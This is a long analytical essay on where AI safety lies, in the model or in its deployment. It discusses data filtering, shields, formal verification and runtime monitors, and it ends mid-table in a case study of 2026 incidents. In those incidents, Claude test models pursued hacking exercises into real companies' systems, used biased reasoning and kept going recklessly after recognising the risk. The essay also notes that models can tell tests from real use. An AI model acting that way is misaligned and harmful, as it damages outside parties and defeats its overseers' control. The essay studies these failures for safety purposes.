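Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This is a claim about where to intervene, and Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves written that aligning models is not useless. The two sides still disagree about how often the model is the best place to intervene, which depends on the harm.

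Biological weapons are a good test, because Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model would have to refuse all help with bioengineering to be sure of not helping a terrorist. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried removing the relevant knowledge instead. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering the training documents for terms connected with dangerous biology. The stricter filter discarded every document it flagged, 8 to 9 per cent of the total. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones.

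On questions about weapons-related biology that is harmless in itself, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to evaluate each possible answer separately rather than choose from a list. Their unrelated abilities did not decline. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text to restore the knowledge, the filtered models still had less of it than the unfiltered model, whereas several hundred steps can consistently undo safeguards added after training.

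Filtering avoids the problem of missing context because the model gives the same poor answer no matter who asks, whether a terrorist or a vaccine researcher. The researcher loses something, but much less than if the model refused to discuss biology. Filtering doesn't work for phishing, because a model that can write a persuasive work email needs no further knowledge to write a phishing email.

The protection has limits, one of which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models did well. A filtered model is therefore more dangerous with a search tool than without one. Adding "circuit breaking", which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a dangerous topic, prevented the models from using the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned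 the model and supplied the text.

Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text or trying to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, while a model can be abusive without precise knowledge.

They concede that 300 million tokens is not very much. It is only about 0.05 per cent of the models' training data, and an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run many thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get, since the public dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Later work has further increased the amount of data an attacker needs. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also suppressed medical knowledge during training. Bringing their one-billion-parameter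 model up to the level of an unfiltered one took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

A commenter on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, where O'Brien summarised the research, objected that a clever model could work out the missing facts from general physics and chemistry. Preventing that would mean removing the general knowledge or reasoning ability that makes the model useful. The available evidence suggests otherwise. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. But their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, which is far too small to show what the strongest models of 2026 could reconstruct.

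Filtering is harder with the huge datasets that companies use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as problems. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still counts filtering among the most durable defences for models whose weights anyone can download, because a user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. It also warns against relying on filtering alone, because researchers do not yet know which training texts produce which capabilities.

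### Agents that see the whole job

In 2024 a typical phishing scammer asked a chatbot for one email. In 2026 an agent may find the victims, write the messages, build the fake login page and collect the passwords. An agent that does the whole job can tell where the link in the email leads, which the chatbot could not. To hide the purpose, the scammer has to split the work across separate sessions and assemble the results, which takes more effort and skill.

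Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They describe a similar series of steps that may be combined only in the attacker's code, so each request looks innocent. They also oppose giving models more information to help them judge a user's intent. That would violate *least privilege*, the security rule that each part of a system should have only the access it needs, and it would create new ways to steal personal data.

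The principle of least privilege is a good reason not to let a model read someone's private messages just to check their motives, but it is no reason to ignore what an agent already sees in the course of its work. A bigger problem is that this extra information may be false. Companies hire security firms to send fake phishing emails to their own staff, and a criminal can tell an agent that it is taking part in such an exercise. The agent may then see every step of the attack and still be unable to find out whether the company agreed to it. The use of agents therefore weakens the argument from missing context more when criminals are careless than when they are careful.

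### From misuse to misalignment

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also extend the conclusion to misalignment, writing that the primary defence against a misaligned AI lies downstream of the model, for example in better cybersecurity. The argument from missing context cannot support this extension, because a model that pursues its own aim does not lack information about that aim.

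They rely instead on how organisations adopt technology. A system has to perform reliably in less critical work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions, so one that takes instructions too literally would fail early. They treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can handle through testing, helped by being able to examine a model's internals. But many models can tell common tests from real use, and a model that behaves well only when little is at stake would also pass the early stages, so the argument is much stronger for clumsy models than for deceptive ones.

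In a later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan base their case about misuse on the offence-defence balance, or whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. They favour resilience, such as better screening of synthetic biology orders and helping hospitals and schools find flaws in their software. They argue that restricting models gains a few months at most, because openly available models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. This reasoning depends on facts that can change, and they accept that AI may upset the balance in cybersecurity and put poorly defended institutions at real risk.

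Kapoor and Narayanan's recent writing gives the model a more definite role in safety. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe alignment as one part of a broad set of defences, of which resilience is the most neglected. O'Keefe could agree with most of this, although the title of the 2024 essay suggests a sharper disagreement.

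### Accidents without a broken part

Engineers had reasons to treat safety as a property of whole systems long before language models existed. As the gas tank example showed, a reliable part can still be dangerous. Leveson adds in *Safety-III* that a gun is as reliable in a crowded shopping centre as in an empty desert, and that most major accidents happen while a system is operating with high reliability.

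The argument from emergence begins with accidents that result from the way parts interact, even when every part does what its designers intended. The parts include the operators, the managers and the rules they work under. Nobody can find such an accident by inspecting the parts one at a time, which is why Leveson calls safety an *emergent* property of the whole system.

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies this to AI, with software that predicts where crime will occur as one example. Its developers may adjust the model until its predictions meet a mathematical standard of fairness, but police officers can still use their discretion to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already police heavily. If the developers train the next model on those arrests, the bias returns through the data. The first model met its standard throughout, so testing it alone would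 not have revealed the problem.

Dobbe also discusses a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not brake for a lorry crossing the road in front of it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a crossing lorry, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. The software worked as designed, but the combination of this limitation and a driver who was free to rely on the system was dangerous.

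These cases show that someone has to analyse the whole system, but not that the model contributes little to the danger. A property can depend on several parts and still depend mostly on one. In the invented example of runs A and B, run B's policy committed 200 harmful acts per 10,000 tasks on the live network. Replacing it with run A's policy would cut the figure to 2, and moving it to the isolated machine would cut it to 1. Either change removes at least 99 per cent of the harm, because that harm requires both the bad policy and the live network.

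The better place to act then depends on what each repair costs and how many systems share the part being repaired. If 1,000 companies run the same policy on 1,000 different networks, the developer can fix the policy once, while each network would need its own fix. If one company runs many policies on a single network, securing the network is probably easier. Dobbe's suggestions after the Tesla crash include both kinds of repair: improving the vision system so that it detects predictable hazards such as a crossing lorry, or restricting its use to situations where its errors cannot be dangerous.

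### Fragile glasses and front-door keys

Philosophers call properties of this kind *dispositions*, which are tendencies to do something under certain conditions. Fragility, for example, is the tendency to break when struck. Most philosophers regard fragility as *intrinsic*, meaning it depends only on the object itself, so a perfect duplicate of a fragile glass is fragile wherever it is. Packing the glass in foam makes it less likely to break, but the glass is as fragile as before.

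Jennifer McKitrick argued in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003) that other dispositions are *extrinsic*: they depend partly on an object's surroundings. One example is a key's power to open a particular door. If someone changes the lock, the key loses that power, although the key itself has not changed. The key can still open any lock of the old shape, and that power is intrinsic.

The policy from run B has dispositions of both kinds. When connected to a particular kind of network, it tends to commit about 200 harmful acts per 10,000 tasks. This tendency is like fragility in that every copy of the policy has it, including a copy on an isolated machine that has done almost no harm. A given copy's safety where it now runs is more like the power to open the front door, because it can change if someone connects the machine to a network.

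A claim that a policy is safe in a named class of environments is therefore a claim about the model, just as "this key opens locks of this shape" is a claim about the key. "The model is safe" is incomplete because its truth also depends on the environments and on how much harm is tolerable. Society can lower the tolerable level of harm without anyone changing the model or its surroundings.

Both sides can accept this, but they dispute whether anyone can name a class of environments that covers the way people will use the model and in which its harm stays within the limit. For sexual images of children, the class can be very wide, since a model that never produces them is safe in that respect almost everywhere. For a model without knowledge of dangerous biology, the class must be narrower, limited to environments where nobody supplies the missing facts. For persuasive emails, the class would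 have to exclude senders with bad intentions, and the developer of a general-purpose model usually cannot check for them. Carmakers face a similar difficulty when they set an operational design domain, but they can detect some of the relevant conditions, such as rain.

### Safety without a standard

In *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, David Manheim argues that people usually claim an AI model is safe without defining what would count as failure. Manheim compares a model with a metal rod, which engineers can rate for a certain load, duration and temperature range and then test. Nobody has written a comparable specification of what a language model must and must not do or where people must not use it. Manheim concludes that a model is unsafe if its developer releases it without stating its safe uses and verifying that it meets a relevant standard.

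One commenter replied that a rod that meets a safety standard would be just as strong if the standard did not exist. Building an untested rod into a car would be foolish, but only because the builder would not know whether it was strong enough. Another commenter pointed out that people can sensibly discuss the situations in which a grizzly bear is safe, even though there is no standard for grizzly bears.

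Manheim agreed that some things are safe despite our ignorance and offered a narrower thesis, roughly that nobody can claim a system is safe in a particular way unless they can say what being unsafe in that way would mean. That version is correct. "Safe" has no definite meaning until a standard specifies the class of environments and the tolerable level ε, although the policy does the same amount of harm with or without a standard.

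Another comment in the discussion goes further than Manheim's thesis, claiming that only applications are unsafe, not models, apart from some exotic cases. But the same commenter says an outside test of GPT-4 showed that the model was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways in any system that was not already dangerous without it. That is a claim about the trained policy across a very wide class of environments, so it is hard to reconcile with the view that only applications can be safe or unsafe.

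### Who is responsible

Somebody has to set the tolerable level of harm, and at present AI developers largely set it for their own models. This is one of the complaints in *The Conscience Fallacy*, where Singhal argues that developers and lawmakers have made the model the culprit for decisions that people took. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A model's judgement comes from the people who produced its training data, ranked its answers and wrote the principles it follows. People also set the thresholds that decide which safeguards surround it.
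2. Developers' safety frameworks, and the laws built on them, describe failure as something a model does, such as evading control or deceiving its developer.
3. Investigators who begin with that description look for the fault in the model and repair it there, while the people behind the model stay out of the record.
4. Good behaviour by the model is therefore not enough to show that the whole arrangement of people and machines is safe.

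Singhal compares a trained model to a speed bump, an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour. An engineer who wants drivers to slow down can build a bump that keeps slowing cars after the engineer leaves. Training likewise encodes people's judgements in weights that keep operating without those people, although it sometimes produces behaviour none of them expected.

Singhal supports the second step with the wording of the rules. OpenAI's framework, for instance, treats a model's ability to survive and copy itself as a concern whether the model acts on instructions or on its own initiative, so the definition leaves out the person who might give the instructions. The researcher Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator takes the blame for a machine that they barely controlled. Singhal sees the reverse here, with the machine blamed for what people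 do.

Singhal's argument confuses who is responsible for a hazard with where the hazard is. Suppose a building has a cracked beam because a manager skipped an inspection. The manager is responsible, but the crack is in the beam, and firing the manager would not repair it. Similarly, researchers were responsible for training GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misbehave on unrelated topics. But the resulting tendency was in the weights, and any copy of them would have had it too.

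One of Singhal's own observations gives a reason to examine the model closely. In most institutions, several people handle an important decision and can catch each other's mistakes. A model puts much of that judgement into a single set of weights, so one skewed guideline for ranking answers can affect every deployment at once unless a later check catches the error. A developer can correct such a fault at its source, so that thousands of customers don't each have to guard against it.

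Singhal accepts that safeguards in the model are necessary and denies only that they are sufficient. Singhal also acknowledges that the frameworks assess some deployment risks and assign responsibility within the company. The essay's claim is about what should be called "safety" and leaves open how well the safeguards work, so it gives no reason to think that the hazard is usually outside the model.

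There is reason to look beyond the model after something goes wrong. If a company trained on bad data because nobody had time to read it, retraining may remove the fault, but the same haste can produce another. Narayanan and Kapoor add that companies have an interest in treating safety as a property of the model, because they would then be liable only when the model failed to meet its guarantees. Singhal proposes that incident reports record who made the decisions as well as what the model did. A report on the Tesla crash, for example, would include the software's failure to detect a crossing lorry and the names of those who approved a design that let drivers look away.

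## Making the environment carry the safety claim

A developer who doubts that a model is safe can try to limit the harm from its faults by controlling its environment. The resulting environment claim covers every policy in a stated class, so it can still hold after retraining, fine-tuning or a change of supplier. Engineers have proved some environment claims mathematically, but each proof is about a description of the environment, and the real environment may differ from it.

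### Overriding unsafe actions

A *shield* is a program that stands between a learned policy and the world and blocks actions that could lead to harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains how to compute one, using a hot-water tank as an example. The tank holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. A learning agent controls the valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

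The shield has to act before the tank is full, because an open valve must stay open for three seconds and can let in 6 litres. It therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since from 93 the level can reach at most 99. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 in the three seconds after the valve closes.

To find these limits, the method treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes any move that the designer's model allows, such as a change in the water level, and the agent responds with an action. An algorithm finds every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows only actions that keep the system within those states, either by giving the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or by replacing any unsafe action it chooses. Alshiekh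 and colleagues prove that the shielded agent never breaks the safety rules, whichever learning algorithm trained it, provided the environment behaves as the model allows.

If the shield counts as part of the environment, this is a claim about the environment that covers every policy that can work the valve, including one designed to cause a flood. In another experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. It was still crashing at the end of training without a shield, but never crashed with one.

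The policy itself may remain unsafe. If the agent receives the ordinary reward whenever the shield replaces its action, training does not discourage it from choosing unsafe actions. Penalizing those choices helps, but the final policy may still make some of them. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training, and the proof does not cover a copy of the policy that runs without it.

Simplex, an older engineering design, pairs an advanced controller with a simple backup that engineers already trust. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a version in which a monitor only has to check that the backup could still recover from wherever the next few steps would lead, so nobody has to verify that the advanced controller is safe.

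Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and its backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, which stops it in 10 metres. The monitor checks ten times a second, so the drone covers 1 metre between checks. At 11.5 metres from the wall, another metre would still leave enough room to stop, so the learned controller stays in charge. At 10.5 metres, another metre would not leave enough room, so the backup controller brakes and the drone stops half a metre from the wall. The drone stops in time with any learned controller, however badly trained. But if a tailwind reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 12.5 metres to stop and hits the wall.

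### A shield with the wrong model

A correct proof can fail to protect a robot if its assumptions about the environment are wrong. In a hypothetical example, a robot moves around a grid whose bottom row, row 0, is lava. The designer assumes that the robot always moves exactly one cell, so the shield only blocks downward moves from row 1. But the floor is slippery, and one downward move in ten carries the robot two cells. The shield allows downward moves from row 2, and the robot has only a 12 per cent chance of surviving 20 of them.

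The designer can allow for sliding and compute a new shield. The table shows whether the robot is safe on three kinds of floor.

| Longest slide in the model | Downward moves blocked | Floor with no slides | Floor with one-cell slides | Floor with two-cell slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | From row 1 | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| One cell | From rows 1 and 2 | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Two cells | From rows 1, 2 and 3 | Safe | Safe | Safe |

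The two more cautious shields can keep the robot from reaching its goal. If the goal is in row 1, they let the robot get there only by sliding, so on a dry floor it never arrives.

The proof for the water tank has the same gap. The shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so in the game that produces it, any state where the world has departed from the model counts as a win for the agent. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method, but they argue that a model is unavoidable when an action's safety depends on the state of the environment, because otherwise nobody could know which actions to block.

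Their grid experiments used a precise model, which is possible when the environment is itself a program. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides software that generates the model from a simulated grid, such as a slippery path beside lava, with a single command, and the user does not have to write or read it. The same method can't generate a model of a hospital ward, because a ward is not a program.

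### Checking a network and checking a flight

Some researchers prove properties of the neural network without modeling its environment. The best-studied case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. It originally used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. The networks use the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft to choose one of five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict" (no turn needed).

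*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Each property requires the output to meet some condition for every input in a certain range. The researchers proved for 42 networks that if the other aircraft is directly ahead, within stated limits, the advice is never "clear of conflict". For one network, they proved that the advice is always to turn strongly right when a nearby aircraft approaches from the left. Another network failed its test by giving advice that disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain it. The program ran out of time on one property.

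These proofs relate a network's numerical inputs to the advice it outputs. They do not model the aircraft, and Katz and colleagues left open whether an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined that question by analysing the networks together with a model of the two aircraft. The model favours the networks by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows all advice immediately, and the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed. An encounter is unsafe if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

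The program worked backwards from the unsafe positions. For each group of positions, it computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and which of those earlier positions would have produced the advice in question. It repeated this until no earlier positions remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin. It rounded positions, speeds and headings to keep the number of cases finite, then replayed any collision it found on the original networks.

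The search usually found a real near-collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the system advised it to turn back into that path. This doesn't contradict the earlier proofs, because a network that always advises a turn when another aircraft is ahead can still advise the wrong turn in a different encounter.

Bak and Tran also proved that a version of the system that rounds its inputs never allows a near-collision in their model if the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof involved 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It does not cover the original networks, which do not round their inputs, and it requires a speed of at least about 1,100 kilometres an hour, which is faster than airliners usually fly. At 964 feet per second, the original networks produced a near-collision.

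Random testing would probably have missed that case. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters in which the aircraft were also closing vertically. The few near-collisions they found all involved an aircraft flying at 343 feet per second or less.

### Restricting where a policy runs

Bak and Tran's speed range is a simple operational design domain, or set of stated operating conditions. Restricting the domain limits the safety claim to fewer environments, but the claim is still about a particular policy, so the restriction does not protect against every policy. It can still make a system safer without changing the weights.

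Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has by far the longest record of this kind. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's own analysis, which found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. On 11 November, California barred the cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It kept running on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one with no fix yet (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety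 Recalls On The Same Day*, Carscoops, November 2026).

The crash record is strong evidence about the conditions in which Waymo's cars usually drive, but it can hide a serious weakness in rare ones. Suppose comparable human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes, one of them in a construction closure, and Waymo's cars had 18. If the cars crashed in closures at ten times the human rate, about 10 of their 18 crashes would have happened there, but their total would still be 82 per cent lower than the human drivers'.

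Even 270 million miles may include few miles of a particular kind. If one mile in 100,000 passes through a closure, the cars have driven 2,700 such miles. If none of those miles had an injury crash, we could conclude only, by the rule of three, that the injury crash rate in closures is below about one per 900 miles. The events that led to the ban also injured nobody, so a count of injury crashes would leave them out.

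A good record can also go out of date. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars as they get used to them. The cars would then be driving in a different environment from the one where they earned their record.

A ban on freeways is easy to enforce because freeways are on the map, but a road closure set up an hour ago may not be, so a self-driving car has to recognise it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the car should monitor the assumptions behind its safety claim and switch to a backup before those assumptions fail. The backup would have to meet a smaller set of core safety rules under weaker assumptions about the road. It also has to suit the place, since stopping may be safe on a quiet street but dangerous in the fast lane of a freeway.

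### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this reasoning from cars and aircraft to AI in general. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, and compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

The *guaranteed safe AI* proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it does not. The verifier can check the AI as a whole or each output before it takes effect. If it checks each output, the guarantee covers any policy whose outputs have to pass the check, regardless of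 how the developer trained it or whether anyone understands its internals.

The world model can be vague as long as it is true. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way. For example, a household robot's world model could allow for a child running in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, and the verifier would have to show that the robot is safe in every case.

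They also show how to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε′ at each step, and a policy is provably safe within the model for n steps, then it is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε′)ⁿ.

Suppose ε′ is one in 10,000 and the system takes one step a second. The guaranteed probability of safety is then about 70 per cent over an hour and 0.02 per cent over a day. The true probability may be much higher, because many errors in a model do no harm, but the proof cannot establish a higher figure. This is one reason defenders of the approach suggest verifying an AI for a short period and then checking it again.

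The main objection is that nobody can build an adequate world model for the most worrying cases. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, notes that engineers used formal methods to prove that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain faults, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. Predicting whether a new virus will harm people is much harder. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. For a chatbot that might spread misinformation, it is not even clear whose minds the model should include, because nobody knows who will eventually read a reply.

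A commenter on Dickson's essay explains why this is hard even when everything involved is software. A programmer can prove that a program behaves as intended, but proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database would require a description of every system the program might reach. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds concludes that the approach only moves the problem into the world model, and would rather people spent their time working out the threats directly.

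Defenders reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps, because other people can then look for mistakes, but the assumptions may still be false. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. This does not follow, because the AI only needs to understand the world well enough to make one harmful plan work, while the verifier needs a model good enough to rule out every harmful plan.

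A better reply is to choose narrower specifications. It may be possible to prove that a synthesis machine will never make anything on a list of known pathogens, even though nobody can prove that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless. However, such a proof wouldn't cover a new pathogen.

Recent work has moved towards such narrower problems. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas, called Safeguarded AI. ARIA had planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI for building and checking world models, but dropped the plan because it expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the same abilities soon (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). The programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), reports that £18 million went instead to open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs.

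Another original hope of the programme was a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann thinks timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now starts with cybersecurity, where formal methods already have a good record. In an earlier US project, verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even when it ran on a helicopter that can carry a crew. ARIA's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

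ARIA chose this area partly because results come faster there. It also avoids much of Dickson's objection, because a firewall's surroundings are mostly other software, which is easier to describe exactly than a human body. Ammann adds that as AI produces more of the proofs, people will need to trust only the specifications and the assumptions around them. As proving gets faster, the world model therefore becomes the main thing to check.

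### Policies that find what the designers missed

An environment claim has to hold for every policy in its class, and a capable policy may find actions that the designers did not model. Suppose a warehouse robot's shield blocks every way of damaging goods that its designers know about, but they have overlooked a heating vent that scorches any box left beside it. A robot that puts boxes down at random might leave one there once in 1,000 trips, while a robot that has learned that the spot is always free might do so on every trip. The second robot would then do 1,000 times as much damage with the same shield in the same warehouse.

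The second robot could cause damage without intending to, because training rewards it for finding quick solutions and the shield blocks only the harmful ones that the designers thought of. Bak and Tran's directed search found near-collisions at speeds where 150 million random encounters had produced none. A policy that looks for better ways to do its job is also searching, so a shield's good record with weak policies is poor evidence that it will work with strong ones.

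How serious this is depends on what the policy can do. The agent in charge of the water tank can only open or close a valve, so its designers can consider every action. An AI agent that can write and run its own programs has too many actions for anyone to list. Its developer can narrow the claim to policies below some level of ability, but then has to measure that ability and stop relying on the claim when a new model exceeds the limit. Some developers argue that oversight can keep a deployment safe even when they do not trust the model.

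### Hazard analysis and wider resilience

To rely on the environment, researchers have to find out what a model of it omits. *Hazard analysis* is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, done before it causes any. One common form is the fault tree, which starts with a possible accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Fault trees also show when a second safeguard helps. If two sensors each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if half of each sensor's misses happen in thick fog that blinds both, they fail together about one time in 2,000, roughly 500 times as often. So an analyst has to look for shared causes as well as count safeguards.

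Leveson emphasises that accidents can also happen when no part fails. In her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, analysts check whether each command in a system could lead to harm if it is missing, given when it should not be, given at the wrong time, or ended too soon or too late. Several of Bak and Tran's near-collisions fit this list. In one, the system advised a turn that put the aircraft in danger. In another, it advised a turn as soon as the other aircraft came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get away. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the aircraft met.

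Analysts can still overlook things, so researchers also need to measure how often the world departs from their models. A monitor could record every mismatch between what the model allows and what the sensors detect. By the rule of three, researchers would need about 30,000 independent steps without a mismatch, in realistic conditions, to show with 95% confidence that the model is wrong less than once in 10,000 steps.

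A shield protects people only from the AI systems that have one. Other developers may run similar models without safeguards, so some safety work has to make society less vulnerable to whatever AI it encounters. ARIA has turned to this work, which Ammann calls societal resilience. A verified firewall at a water plant would block the attacks covered by its specification, no matter which model or person launched them. It would not help if an attacker deceived an employee instead, so the plant would also need staff training and a way to run the pumps by hand.

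Ammann lists social questions that mathematics cannot settle, such as how the people affected by a system should decide which risks are acceptable, and how someone who receives a proof can be sure that it is about the system in front of them. For example, a water company cannot rely on a proof about one version of a firewall if it has installed another.

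## A hard case: the 2026 incidents in which test models entered real systems

A company that tests an AI's hacking ability relies on a claim about the environment, namely that nobody outside the test will be harmed, whatever the model does. In 2026 that claim proved false for several tests of Anthropic's Claude models, which broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to the test set-up, but six weeks later it also reported serious faults in the models. By then its researchers had rerun the models with altered evidence, put other models through a similar exercise and searched the training for a cause, so the incidents bear on all three kinds of safety claim.

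### Four incidents

In each incident, Claude was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The prompt did not specify which systems were off limits. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products.

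| Model | What else went wrong in the exercise | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The command for giving up did not work | Broke into an outsider's machine after trying to give up |
| Opus 4.7 | The fictional company had almost the same name as a real one | Attacked the real company in four runs |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down partway through | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognised the company as real |
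| Mythos 5 | The exercise's documents referred to a real software repository | Uploaded malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security firm's database |

Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents on 30 July and found the fourth, the Opus 4.6 case from January, in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

### Two diagnoses

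Anthropic's July 2026 report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the model during a test. Anthropic had instructed the models to break into computers and had told them, wrongly, that they could not reach the internet. A person misled in the same way might also have mistaken real systems for part of the test. Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* found Anthropic's reading defensible on the disclosed facts, though not very reassuring. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues more generally that a harmful action does not establish misalignment, because the model may have had a benign reason for it.

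The July diagnosis therefore depended on what the models believed, which Anthropic had inferred from their written reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, still described a failure of operational security but added two alignment problems. One is biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, examined both in detail. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

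Some of the evidence for bias comes from a test that showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79 per cent of these outputs probably came from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 clearly identified the incoming evidence as real for only about 1 per cent of its actions.

Some of that gap could be reasonable, because Mythos 5 had read the false statement about internet access and the copies had not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the statement justifies putting the chance of a real connection at 1 per cent, and that a certain output is 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seeing that output, Mythos 5 should raise its estimate to only 17 per cent, while a copy that started at 50 per cent should reach 95 per cent. A second independent and equally strong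 output should raise Mythos 5's estimate to 80 per cent, and a third to nearly 99 per cent. The run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so the false statement does little to justify the model's confidence by the end.

### One model, different evidence

To find out what would have stopped the models, Anthropic restarted saved runs from chosen points, changed the evidence the model saw, and recorded what it did next. This method keeps the policy fixed and varies the environment.

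Anthropic added signs that the target was real at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the software. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. But it took actions outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of replays, whether or not the signs were added. This is stronger evidence of recklessness than the 79 per cent is of bias, since the model carried on after acknowledging the risk. It abandoned its original route only when a line of output stated that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the software in 22 per cent of replays.

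Opus 4.7 needed a different kind of warning because it had already recognised that the company was real but assumed the organisers had included it in the exercise.

| Evidence added to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 accessed the real company's system |
|---|---|
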